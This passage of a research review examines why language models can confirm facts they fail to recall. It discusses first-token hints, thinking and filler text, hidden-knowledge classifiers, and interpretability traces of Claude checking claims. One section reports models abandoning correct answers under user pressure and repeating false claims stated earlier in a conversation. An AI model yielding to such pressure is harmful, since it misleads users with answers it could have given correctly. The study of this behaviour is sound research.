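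P(name | question, first token) = P(name | question) / P(first token | question)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Bobby Paterson" a probability of 0.015, and all names beginning with "Bobby" a total of 0.02. It will hardly ever name Paterson unaided, but after the hint "Bobby" his probability is 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75. His name was already among the model's possible answers to the open question, behind many others, and the hint added no information about him.

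### How much one token gives away

A hint also makes a correct guess more likely. Sok and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can still guess Paris when told that it starts with P. A recovered answer may therefore show only that few answers fit both the question and the hint.

In English, the first tokens were three to four characters long on average, and between 20 and 31 percent were single characters, depending on how the model divides up text. Longer first tokens helped more. Qwen-2.5 72B gained 8 points from single characters and 17 points from tokens of four or more characters. On questions translated into several languages, Llama-3.1 70B gained 20 points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. So part of the effect comes from the information in the token.

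To test whether the hint worked only by giving the answer away, the researchers compared it with a generous standard. For each question, they took the model's most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95 percent of the probability, completed each one, and gave credit if any completion was right. The hint still did better than this standard when the correct first token was missing from the list. If the hint worked by giving the answer away, its advantage should have been largest for tokens that begin only one answer in the collection. But for Llama-3.1 8B, the advantage was about 8 points for those tokens and 15 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers.

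This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model also sees the question. "Par" could begin Paris, Paraguay or parsley, but if the question asks for a host of the Olympics, only Paris fits.

### Equally likely wrong beginnings

A *crossed-cue control* addresses the problem more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. They used only questions for which the correct first token was missing from the model's list of likely ones. They then tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. If the answers were Paris and London, the model had to continue from the start of "Paris" and from the start of "London" on each question.

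The researchers chose the pairs so that the model had given both starts about the same probability. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any advantage of the token itself. They then measured how strongly the model favoured particular next tokens after each start. If the model used the hint only to narrow down the possibilities, this preference should be about equally strong after the right start and the wrong one.

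| Model | Questions | Right start continued more confidently | Correct with no hint | Correct from the more confident start | Correct from the right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

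A model with no preference would choose the right start 50 percent of the time. If a model either recognises the right start or chooses at random, a rate of 60 to 67 percent means that it recognises the right start in 20 to 33 percent of cases. The preference is stronger in cases where the right start leads to the right answer. Wrong starts almost never led to right answers, so nearly all the correct answers in the fifth column came from the right start. Llama-3.1 8B therefore preferred the right start in about 84 percent of the cases where it led to the right answer (25.3 / 30.1), and Gemma-3 12B in about 75 percent.

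So true beginnings raise the model's confidence in the rest of the answer more than equally probable false ones do, as the retrieval account predicts. It is less clear that the model has stored the fact itself. If it has stored only that a book's author was Russian, it may have few likely ways to continue "Tur" and many ways to continue "Tho", and would then give Turgenev a higher probability than Thoreau. Llama-3.1 8B still favored the true answers when the researchers matched narrower types, such as cities with cities, but that wouldn't rule out this kind of partial knowledge.

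A model can also recognise a good start to an answer more easily than it can find one. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits. At least one of the 36 resulting answers was correct for 64 percent of the questions, but letting the model choose among them by its own probabilities only raised accuracy from 50 to 52 percent. When its original answer had started with the wrong character, the model continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but more confidently than from its original character only 40 percent of the time. This fits the single-list account, on which a model's own mistake usually ranks above the correct answer.

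### Why thinking helps

Unlike thinking, a hint from a researcher always adds outside information, but the two correct many of the same errors. When Llama-3.1 8B made 16 attempts with written-out reasoning, at least one was right for 77 percent of the errors that giving it the first token as a hint had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors.

Sok and colleagues take success of this kind as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and attribute the criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues tested storage by showing the model the source passage with thinking turned off. One right answer in 16 is a much easier standard to meet, and both a cue and thinking would help with easy questions anyway.

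Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps, using three models that can answer with thinking on or off (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B). Each model answered 1,000 hard questions of many kinds from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions built from simple templates from EntityQuestions, up to 100 times per question in each mode. With thinking on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified the number nearly doubled in some comparisons. Thinking did not appear to help more on the few questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on the rest.

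The researchers propose two mechanisms, which they tested on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is extra computation. A model does some computation for every token, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation to use, whatever the text means. To isolate this effect, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

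The other mechanism is *priming*, in which related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers used a language model to list the facts that Gemini had mentioned while thinking, except those that repeated the question or stated the answer. With thinking off and this list in its prompt, Gemini did considerably better than it did with meaningless text of similar length. The list provided most of the benefit of thinking when a question counted as solved if at least one of many attempts was right.

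When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla without thinking. It gave the right answer, Birendra, after reading its own list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king after filler text. The list is a strong cue because the answer is the next king in the series, but the model still had to supply the name.

This test may leak the answer. The researchers removed statements that linked the right answer to the question, but not every mention of it, because the model might have listed it among other candidates. Where the answer stayed in the list, the model only had to pick it out, which is closer to probed recall.

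Gekhman and colleagues credit priming with most of the benefit of thinking, but filler does surprisingly well on single attempts. Their paper reports the model's ordinary accuracy with thinking as 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, filler alone produced about 77 and 87 percent of the improvement. Priming may matter mainly for answers that the model rarely reaches.

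Thinking can also produce false cues. The researchers used web search to check the facts the model stated in each round of thinking. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1 percent of the time when all the facts were true and 32.2 percent when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4 and 26.4 percent. Some of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

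### Starting a new conversation

Sometimes the problem is a misleading context rather than a missing cue. Dutta and colleagues pressured small models into adopting false answers, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, did so on 98 questions from a checked set of 300. When asked those 98 questions again, it answered 28.6 percent correctly in the same conversation and 85.7 percent in a fresh one. The pressure had not erased the facts, since the weights had not changed.

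However, the wording of the final question also differed between the two conditions. A later test on 46 cases kept the wording the same and changed only what came before the question.

| What came before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including the pressure | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral reply | 42 |
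| Nothing | 41 |

The earlier conversation therefore made a large difference even when the wording was identical. The model did no better with its own correct answer in view than with nothing, though the gap between 32 and 41 could be chance. The final question included an instruction to disregard any prior claims, which the model may have applied to its own answer.

This effect is not general. Of the three models in this test, only Llama's improvement remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six larger models run by outside providers gave up a correct answer 87 times in total. They recovered it 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one.

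These failures also can't be treated as ordinary forgetting. The study covers only facts that the models could already produce, so it can't show that a fresh start would help a model that has never been able to name Oasis. A model under pressure may also simply be going along with the user. In a related test, models repeated the false answer in 70 of 167 cases when it was stated as fact earlier in the conversation, but in only 13 when it appeared there as an unverified quotation.

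The study shows that a retrieval condition depends on the preceding conversation as well as the wording of the question. An access table for Llama 3.2 3B would need one row for a question asked at the start of a conversation and another for the same question asked after a user has argued for a wrong answer. Likewise, if an experimenter asks the which-band question right after a discussion of the Stone Roses, the model might fail more because of the discussion than because of its memory.

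### Some thinking and more thinking

Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that thinking restores missing answers. They raised the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. Open recall didn't change meaningfully at any model size, and overall accuracy on yes/no questions didn't change much either. More effort made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false, and made the Gemini models less biased toward answering yes.

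The studies differ in what they compare and in the facts they use.

| Study | Comparison | Facts | Effect on open recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | No thinking and thinking | Links between named things in Wikipedia | Recovers about half of the encoded facts that the model can't recall directly |
| Gekhman and colleagues | No thinking and thinking | General factual questions, mostly single-step | More right answers in all three models |
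| Davidson and colleagues | Lower and higher effort | Share index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers | No meaningful change |

A short stretch of thinking may be enough to recover most of what thinking can recover. If so, both results could be correct, because Davidson and colleagues instructed their models to reason before answering, and even the low setting probably included some thinking. The filler experiment offers some support, because there too the benefit levelled off and then reversed as the text grew longer.

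The kind of fact may matter as well. Thinking about Love and Money might bring up Friends Again, Glasgow and the other members, any of which could lead to the bassist. It's hard to imagine what related facts would lead to the winning lottery numbers of a particular Tuesday. Priming should therefore help less with numbers than with names, although extra computation could still help with both. Gekhman and colleagues describe a case in which filler enabled the model to give the right year, 2018 instead of 2019, for an inventor's entry into a hall of fame. (One year's difference in one example could easily be luck.)

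Better retrieval may also have had little left to recover, because the largest models' average recall gap on these facts was almost zero after correcting for guessing.

Models may also not think in the right way for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four models trained to reason on two standard sets of factual questions. They conclude that, by default, such models don't reason as well as they can about remembered facts. The models did better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding, and reinforcement learning could improve their recall. If so, raising the effort setting might only produce more of the wrong kind of thinking.

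These explanations remain hypotheses until someone tests the same models on both kinds of fact with no thinking, a little thinking and a lot. If the different starting points explain the disagreement, a little thinking should improve recall of basketball scores too. If the kind of fact explains it, thinking should improve recall of names but not scores, even compared with no thinking.

### Recovery and separate stores

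A defender of fragmented belief can accept all these results. Elga and Rayo could add rows to the access table for a question followed by the first token of its answer, and for a question the model has time to think about. An answer the model gives only after 2,000 tokens of filler is not immediately available, so it belongs in a different row from one given at once. In Bobby Paterson's case, the row for the plain question would contain no answer, and the rows for the first-token hint and for thinking would contain his name.

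The results are harder to fit with the claim that the model keeps the fact in a separate store that the open question doesn't reach. If Paterson's name were in such a store, the token "Bobby" would have to open it, although many other names begin with the same token. And in the imagined case his name already had a small probability among the answers to the plain question, so that question did reach it weakly. Filler is also hard to explain this way, because it has no content that could direct the model to a particular store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that extra computation gives the model time to search under more headings, but a slow search of a single store would give the same results.

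Access tables avoid these difficulties because they imply nothing about storage. But the results don't support them, because a table could also have recorded the opposite result. If the first token had never helped, the new row would have been empty. The retrieval account could have failed this test, because it predicted that true hints would have more effect than equally probable false ones.

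## Whether one internal state lies behind both answers

Cues and thinking change what a model can produce, but they don't show whether it uses the same information when it confirms that the band was Oasis and when it tries to name the band. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's activations or look across many answers for a pattern that a single internal state would produce.

The three readings lead to different expectations. If the model has one stored fact that some questions fail to reach, changing that fact should change the answers to all the questions that do reach it. If the model keeps the fact in separate stores, as one version of the fragmentation view holds, changing one store should not change answers that depend on another. If there is no single belief, the model may confirm the fact by one procedure and produce it by another, with nothing to make them agree.

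### Scoring answers from outside and inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more factual knowledge than their answers express, and called any excess *hidden knowledge*. (Gekhman also led the later study of why thinking helps recall.) They needed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's answers and to its activations. They therefore collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and calculate

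K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a yes-bias that raises them all without changing their order doesn't affect it.

The researchers compare three external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities. The first is the probability that the model produces the answer when asked the open question, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. For the third, they show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the verdict "correct". The first two scores reflect open recall and the third reflects probed recall. The internal score comes from a classifier that reads the model's activations for the question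 and a candidate answer and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, but omits the length-adjusted score, for which K was 2/8.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal classifier |
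|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", yet it gives "Volvo Buses" a slightly higher probability of being correct. A single ranked list can't produce both orders. The conflict is mild, though, because a model that accepts any answer with a probability above one half would accept both. The conflict also depends on the wording, since "BMW" ranks above plain "Volvo" on both scores.

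The classifier puts the candidates in the right order but scores even the best one at only 0.465. If it had to accept or reject each candidate with a threshold of 0.5, it would reject all six. K therefore measures only how well the classifier ranks answers.

### How much the classifier adds

The study used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B), which are small and old by current standards. The roughly 1,700 questions were about whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. Each model gave one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 by sampling. For 64 percent of the questions, the reference answer was not among these, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

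Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked the answers and agreed with human markers more than 99 percent of the time. But wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so marking every answer wrong would have been about 98 percent accurate. When the model marked an answer correct, it was right between 91 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the subject, which is more reassuring.

The classifier had a higher average K than the best external score for all three models on all four subjects. On average, its K was 40 percent higher (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, whose own judgments of the candidates already reflected most of the information the classifier used.

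The comparison between the external scores is more relevant to the recall gap. In every case, the models ranked answers better when judging them than when producing them. Lucky guesses and yes-bias can't explain this, because both scores ranked the same candidates and only the order counted. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model says yes or no just by applying a threshold to the list from which it produces names. However, the probability of producing an answer also depends on how common its wording is, and adjusting for length only partly corrects for this. A fairer test would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer before ranking the answers.

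### Correct answers that never appear

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers report that for 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given it. The figure was 7.2 percent when they counted only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

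The chance that an answer with probability p never appears in 1,000 samples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 37 percent if p is 0.001 and 5 percent if p is 0.003. So p was probably below about 0.003 for these answers, but not necessarily zero. They resemble the imagined case of Bobby Paterson, whose name was among the model's possible answers but far down the list.

Gekhman and colleagues say that the model perfectly knows such an answer. A random order of 50 candidates would put the correct one first only 2 percent of the time, so the classifier does much better than chance. But partial knowledge could also put the correct answer first. Suppose a model encodes only that a novel is Finnish, and its wrong answers are nearly all English names. The correct author could then come first because it is the only Finnish name on the list.

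The researchers also used the scores to choose a final answer, which shows how much hidden knowledge matters in practice. The figures are averages over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Classifier's favourite among the samples | 23.7% |
| Classifier's favourite, with the correct answer always included | 32.0% |
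| A perfect judge of the samples | 44.3% |

When the models had produced a correct answer at least once, the classifier picked it only a little more than half the time. It scored 1.4 points higher than choosing the most probable sample, consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that models improve very little by checking their own answers to trivia questions. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised the score by another 8 points, so some knowledge seems not to show up in sampling. But even then, the classifier was wrong on about two-thirds of questions.

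### Whether the classifier learned the task itself

Because an internal classifier is trained on labelled examples, it might learn to solve the task instead of detecting what the model already knows. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because learning whom Ann married would reveal whom her husband married. The classifier is also linear, meaning that it converts one weighted sum of the activations to a probability. It has no information of its own about couples missing from its training data, so that information has to come from the model.

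They also trained the classifier mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If the correct examples had come mainly from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, the classifier could have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. The researchers describe this risk but didn't test how serious it is.

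Their classifier could have learned only which answers the model gives high probability, because the correct examples were the model's preferred answers and the wrong ones were unusual samples. But a classifier that had learned only this would rank an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples near the bottom. Theirs sometimes ranks such an answer first, so it must have learned something else too.

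The classifier could still have learned to combine information that the model doesn't combine. The activations might represent both the novel and a candidate's name as Finnish, while only the classifier has learned that a match suggests the candidate is correct. The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier was trained on 2,000 labelled examples and the external scores used none. Under the study's definition, hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers report results for only three. Better prompts, or training the model to judge answers on the same examples, might shrink the difference between the internal and external scores.

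Even a perfect classifier would show only that the activations contain the information. The researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the model's answers changed, so the study doesn't show that the model uses what it represents, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires.

A further limitation for the recall gap is that the classifier reads the activations after the candidate has appeared in the text, which makes it in effect another test of probed recall. It could show that a model distinguishes Oasis from other bands once someone has mentioned Oasis, but not that the model represents the name while it generates an answer to the which-band question.

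In early experiments, classifiers did about equally well whether the candidate appeared as the model's own answer to the open question or as a proposal for it to check. A single internal state used in both settings would explain this, but so would two separate states that are equally easy to read. Training a classifier in one setting and testing it in the other without further training would be more informative.

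### Internal and stated judgments when the framing changes

If one internal state determines what a model says is true, the model's internal and stated judgments should change together. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined both in 16 open models, using statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. They tested whether a model would still treat true statements as true once certain statements that are neither true nor false counted as true. Some of these statements were invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others came from well-known fiction.

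For the internal test, the researchers trained a classifier to separate true statements from all the others, then trained it again with the invented statements labelled as true. For the stated test, they asked the models whether each statement was true, false or neither, first without context and then with 100 of the invented statements in the prompt. They counted a *retraction* when a true statement was judged true the first time but not the second.

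With invented statements, retractions reached 32.7 percent of all the true statements in the internal test and 36.3 percent in the stated test. Those totals include statements that hadn't passed the first time. The table instead uses the study's counts to calculate retractions as a share of the statements that had passed.

| Subject | Internal: passed at first | Internal: then retracted | Stated: passed at first | Stated: then retracted |
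|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 94% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Medical uses | 77% | 6% | 41% | 66% |
| Word meanings | 70% | 47% | 40% | 53% |

The classifiers initially accepted many more true statements than the models did. A fair test of whether this reflects hidden knowledge would also count the false statements the classifiers accepted, which the table doesn't show. Some of the models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which may have made the three-option question difficult for them.

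The two tests give different results for which subjects are least stable. Word meanings have the most internal retractions and the fewest stated ones. Dies and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the stated test began with different numbers of accepted statements to retract. Adjusting for this removes some of the reversal, since cities no longer have the highest stated rate, but word meanings still have the lowest. In both tests, invented statements cause more retractions than familiar fictional ones in every subject.

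But the two tests measure different kinds of change. Retraining the classifier moves the boundary that the researchers draw between true and untrue, but leaves the model and its activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" unchanged. An internal retraction therefore shows that the activations for invented and true statements are hard to separate, not that the model has changed. In the stated test, the prompt changes, and the activations change with it.

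Researchers could compare internal and stated judgments directly by adding the invented statements to the prompt and applying the original classifier to the new activations. If the model stopped calling a statement true but the classifier still labelled it true, the model might only be adapting its answer to the prompt. If both judgments changed, a single internal state behind them would be more plausible.

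### How Claude confirms that bananas are yellow

Altering a model's internal states can show what its answers depend on. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the source of the claim that Claude has separate mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming it. The paper is about methods and describes the experiment in one short section. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Claude model, to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. It said yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red" in the question, it said no.

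The model's answer about whether a banana is a given colour depended on certain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some, which the researchers call concordance heads, respond when the colour and the fruit match, while others, called discordance heads, respond when they clash. The heads then activate *features*, patterns of activation that the researchers associate with particular concepts, in this case plausible properties or discordant statements, and these features lead the model to answer yes or no. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

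To check this, they weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the input to these heads, which changed the model's answer from yes to no. Amplifying the output of even one head could reverse the answer, though changing a no to a yes took stronger amplification than changing a yes to a no. The researchers suggest that a claim has to pass several checks to be judged correct, but failing one is enough for it to be judged incorrect. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 at a glance because the number is far too large.

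The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", the model appears to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, again with no clear sign that it calculated the answer first. If it checks facts about bands in a similar way, it could match "Oasis" with "the Boardwalk" and answer yes without being able to produce the name, which could explain the recall gap.

But the researchers traced only the model's answers to a true and a false yes/no question, and didn't report a trace of the open question "What colour is a banana?" They infer that confirming is separate from producing because they saw no recall step inside the yes/no answer. They also cite other researchers' work supporting this distinction, which identified heads that check consistency in open models. The Decoder's report that Claude's two mechanisms aren't connected goes beyond the published results. The tracing could also have missed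 a recall step. Anthropic cautions that this method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Separate mechanisms for answering an open question and checking a proposed answer can also use the same stored information. The concordance heads may get the link between bananas and yellow from a colour the model already retrieved when it processed the word "banana". In that case, the model could use the same information to answer the open question. Or the link may be in the heads' own weights, in which case the model may have a second copy. The researchers found strong inputs from the word "banana", many of them from general features of nouns, but say they don't yet know exactly what the heads use.

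The same paper traces how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model activated a "correct answer" feature on 1945, which led it to choose that option, and the researchers could change its choice by moving the feature to another year. Similar features appeared when the model confirmed that bananas are yellow, though the researchers don't say whether they are the same features. Both kinds of probed recall may therefore depend on marking a candidate as correct.

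A direct test would start with a fact that the model can both produce and confirm. Researchers could alter the activations for "banana" until the model answered "red" when asked what colour bananas are, then make the same alteration before asking the yes/no question. If the model now confirmed red and rejected yellow, but still answered correctly about the fruit's shape and taste, both answers would probably depend on the same information about colour. If only the open answer changed, the model might have two copies of that information, or the alteration might have affected something that the yes/no question doesn't use.

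### One degree of belief behind many decisions

Researchers can also look for a single state without examining the model's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict many different answers. The cases concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

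They gave nine models 500 cases from each area and asked for 16 outputs about every case. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings of how likely the event was, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. If z is the degree of belief, they assume that the probability of deciding to act follows

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above 0

The values of α and β can differ between decisions, but z must be the same for all outputs in a case. The researchers estimated z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

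For the most capable models, the predictions ordered about 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. A second number should have helped if a model had used one belief to state probabilities and an unrelated one to make decisions, so the lack of improvement is evidence against fragmented belief in these tasks.

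A flexible enough formula could make one number fit any behaviour, and Norby's objection to fragments is similar. Wilder makes the related point elsewhere that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The simple formula partly answers the worry about flexibility, because it only allows a higher degree of belief to increase the tendency to act. The best models' decisions also remained predictable in areas and with question forms that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula.

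In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the whole set of answers, measured as the improvement over guessing. For example, suppose the other 15 outputs together put 90 percent of pairs in the right order and the stated probability alone managed 87 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the stated probability would recover 37 of the 40 percentage points gained, or about 92 percent. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about measuring credences, at least for strong models that judge evidence in front of them.

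None of the 16 outputs tested open factual recall. Every question named the event the model had to judge, and the prompt supplied the patient's data or the record of the game. A model could do very well on all 16 and still fail to produce the name of the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk.

The weaker models show how a single state can lead to conflicting answers. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision in three ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above one third, told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet at odds of 2 to 1. All three should lead to the same choice, but weaker models often needed more confidence to bet. A model whose degree of belief is 0.4 would make conflicting choices from that one belief if it acted above 0.33 when given a threshold but bet only above 0.5. These effects largely disappeared in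 the strongest model. A model might likewise need more confidence to name a band than to confirm its name, without having two beliefs about the band.

The state also depends partly on the conversation. In a further experiment, the researchers had two models each write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So if a model reasons separately before the yes/no question and before the which-band question, its two answers may differ because its reasoning differed.

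The same approach could be applied to recall. Suppose each fact has a single strength in the model, and confirming a fact requires less strength than producing it. The model should then be able to confirm nearly every fact it can produce. If confirming and producing were instead unrelated, a model that could confirm 60 percent of the facts and produce 40 percent would fail to confirm 40 percent of the facts it produced, which is 16 percent of all the facts. Davidson and colleagues' data on share prices, basketball scores and lottery draws would allow this comparison. It would have to be between facts with similar coverage in the training text, because heavy coverage could strengthen two separate stores at once and make them look like one.
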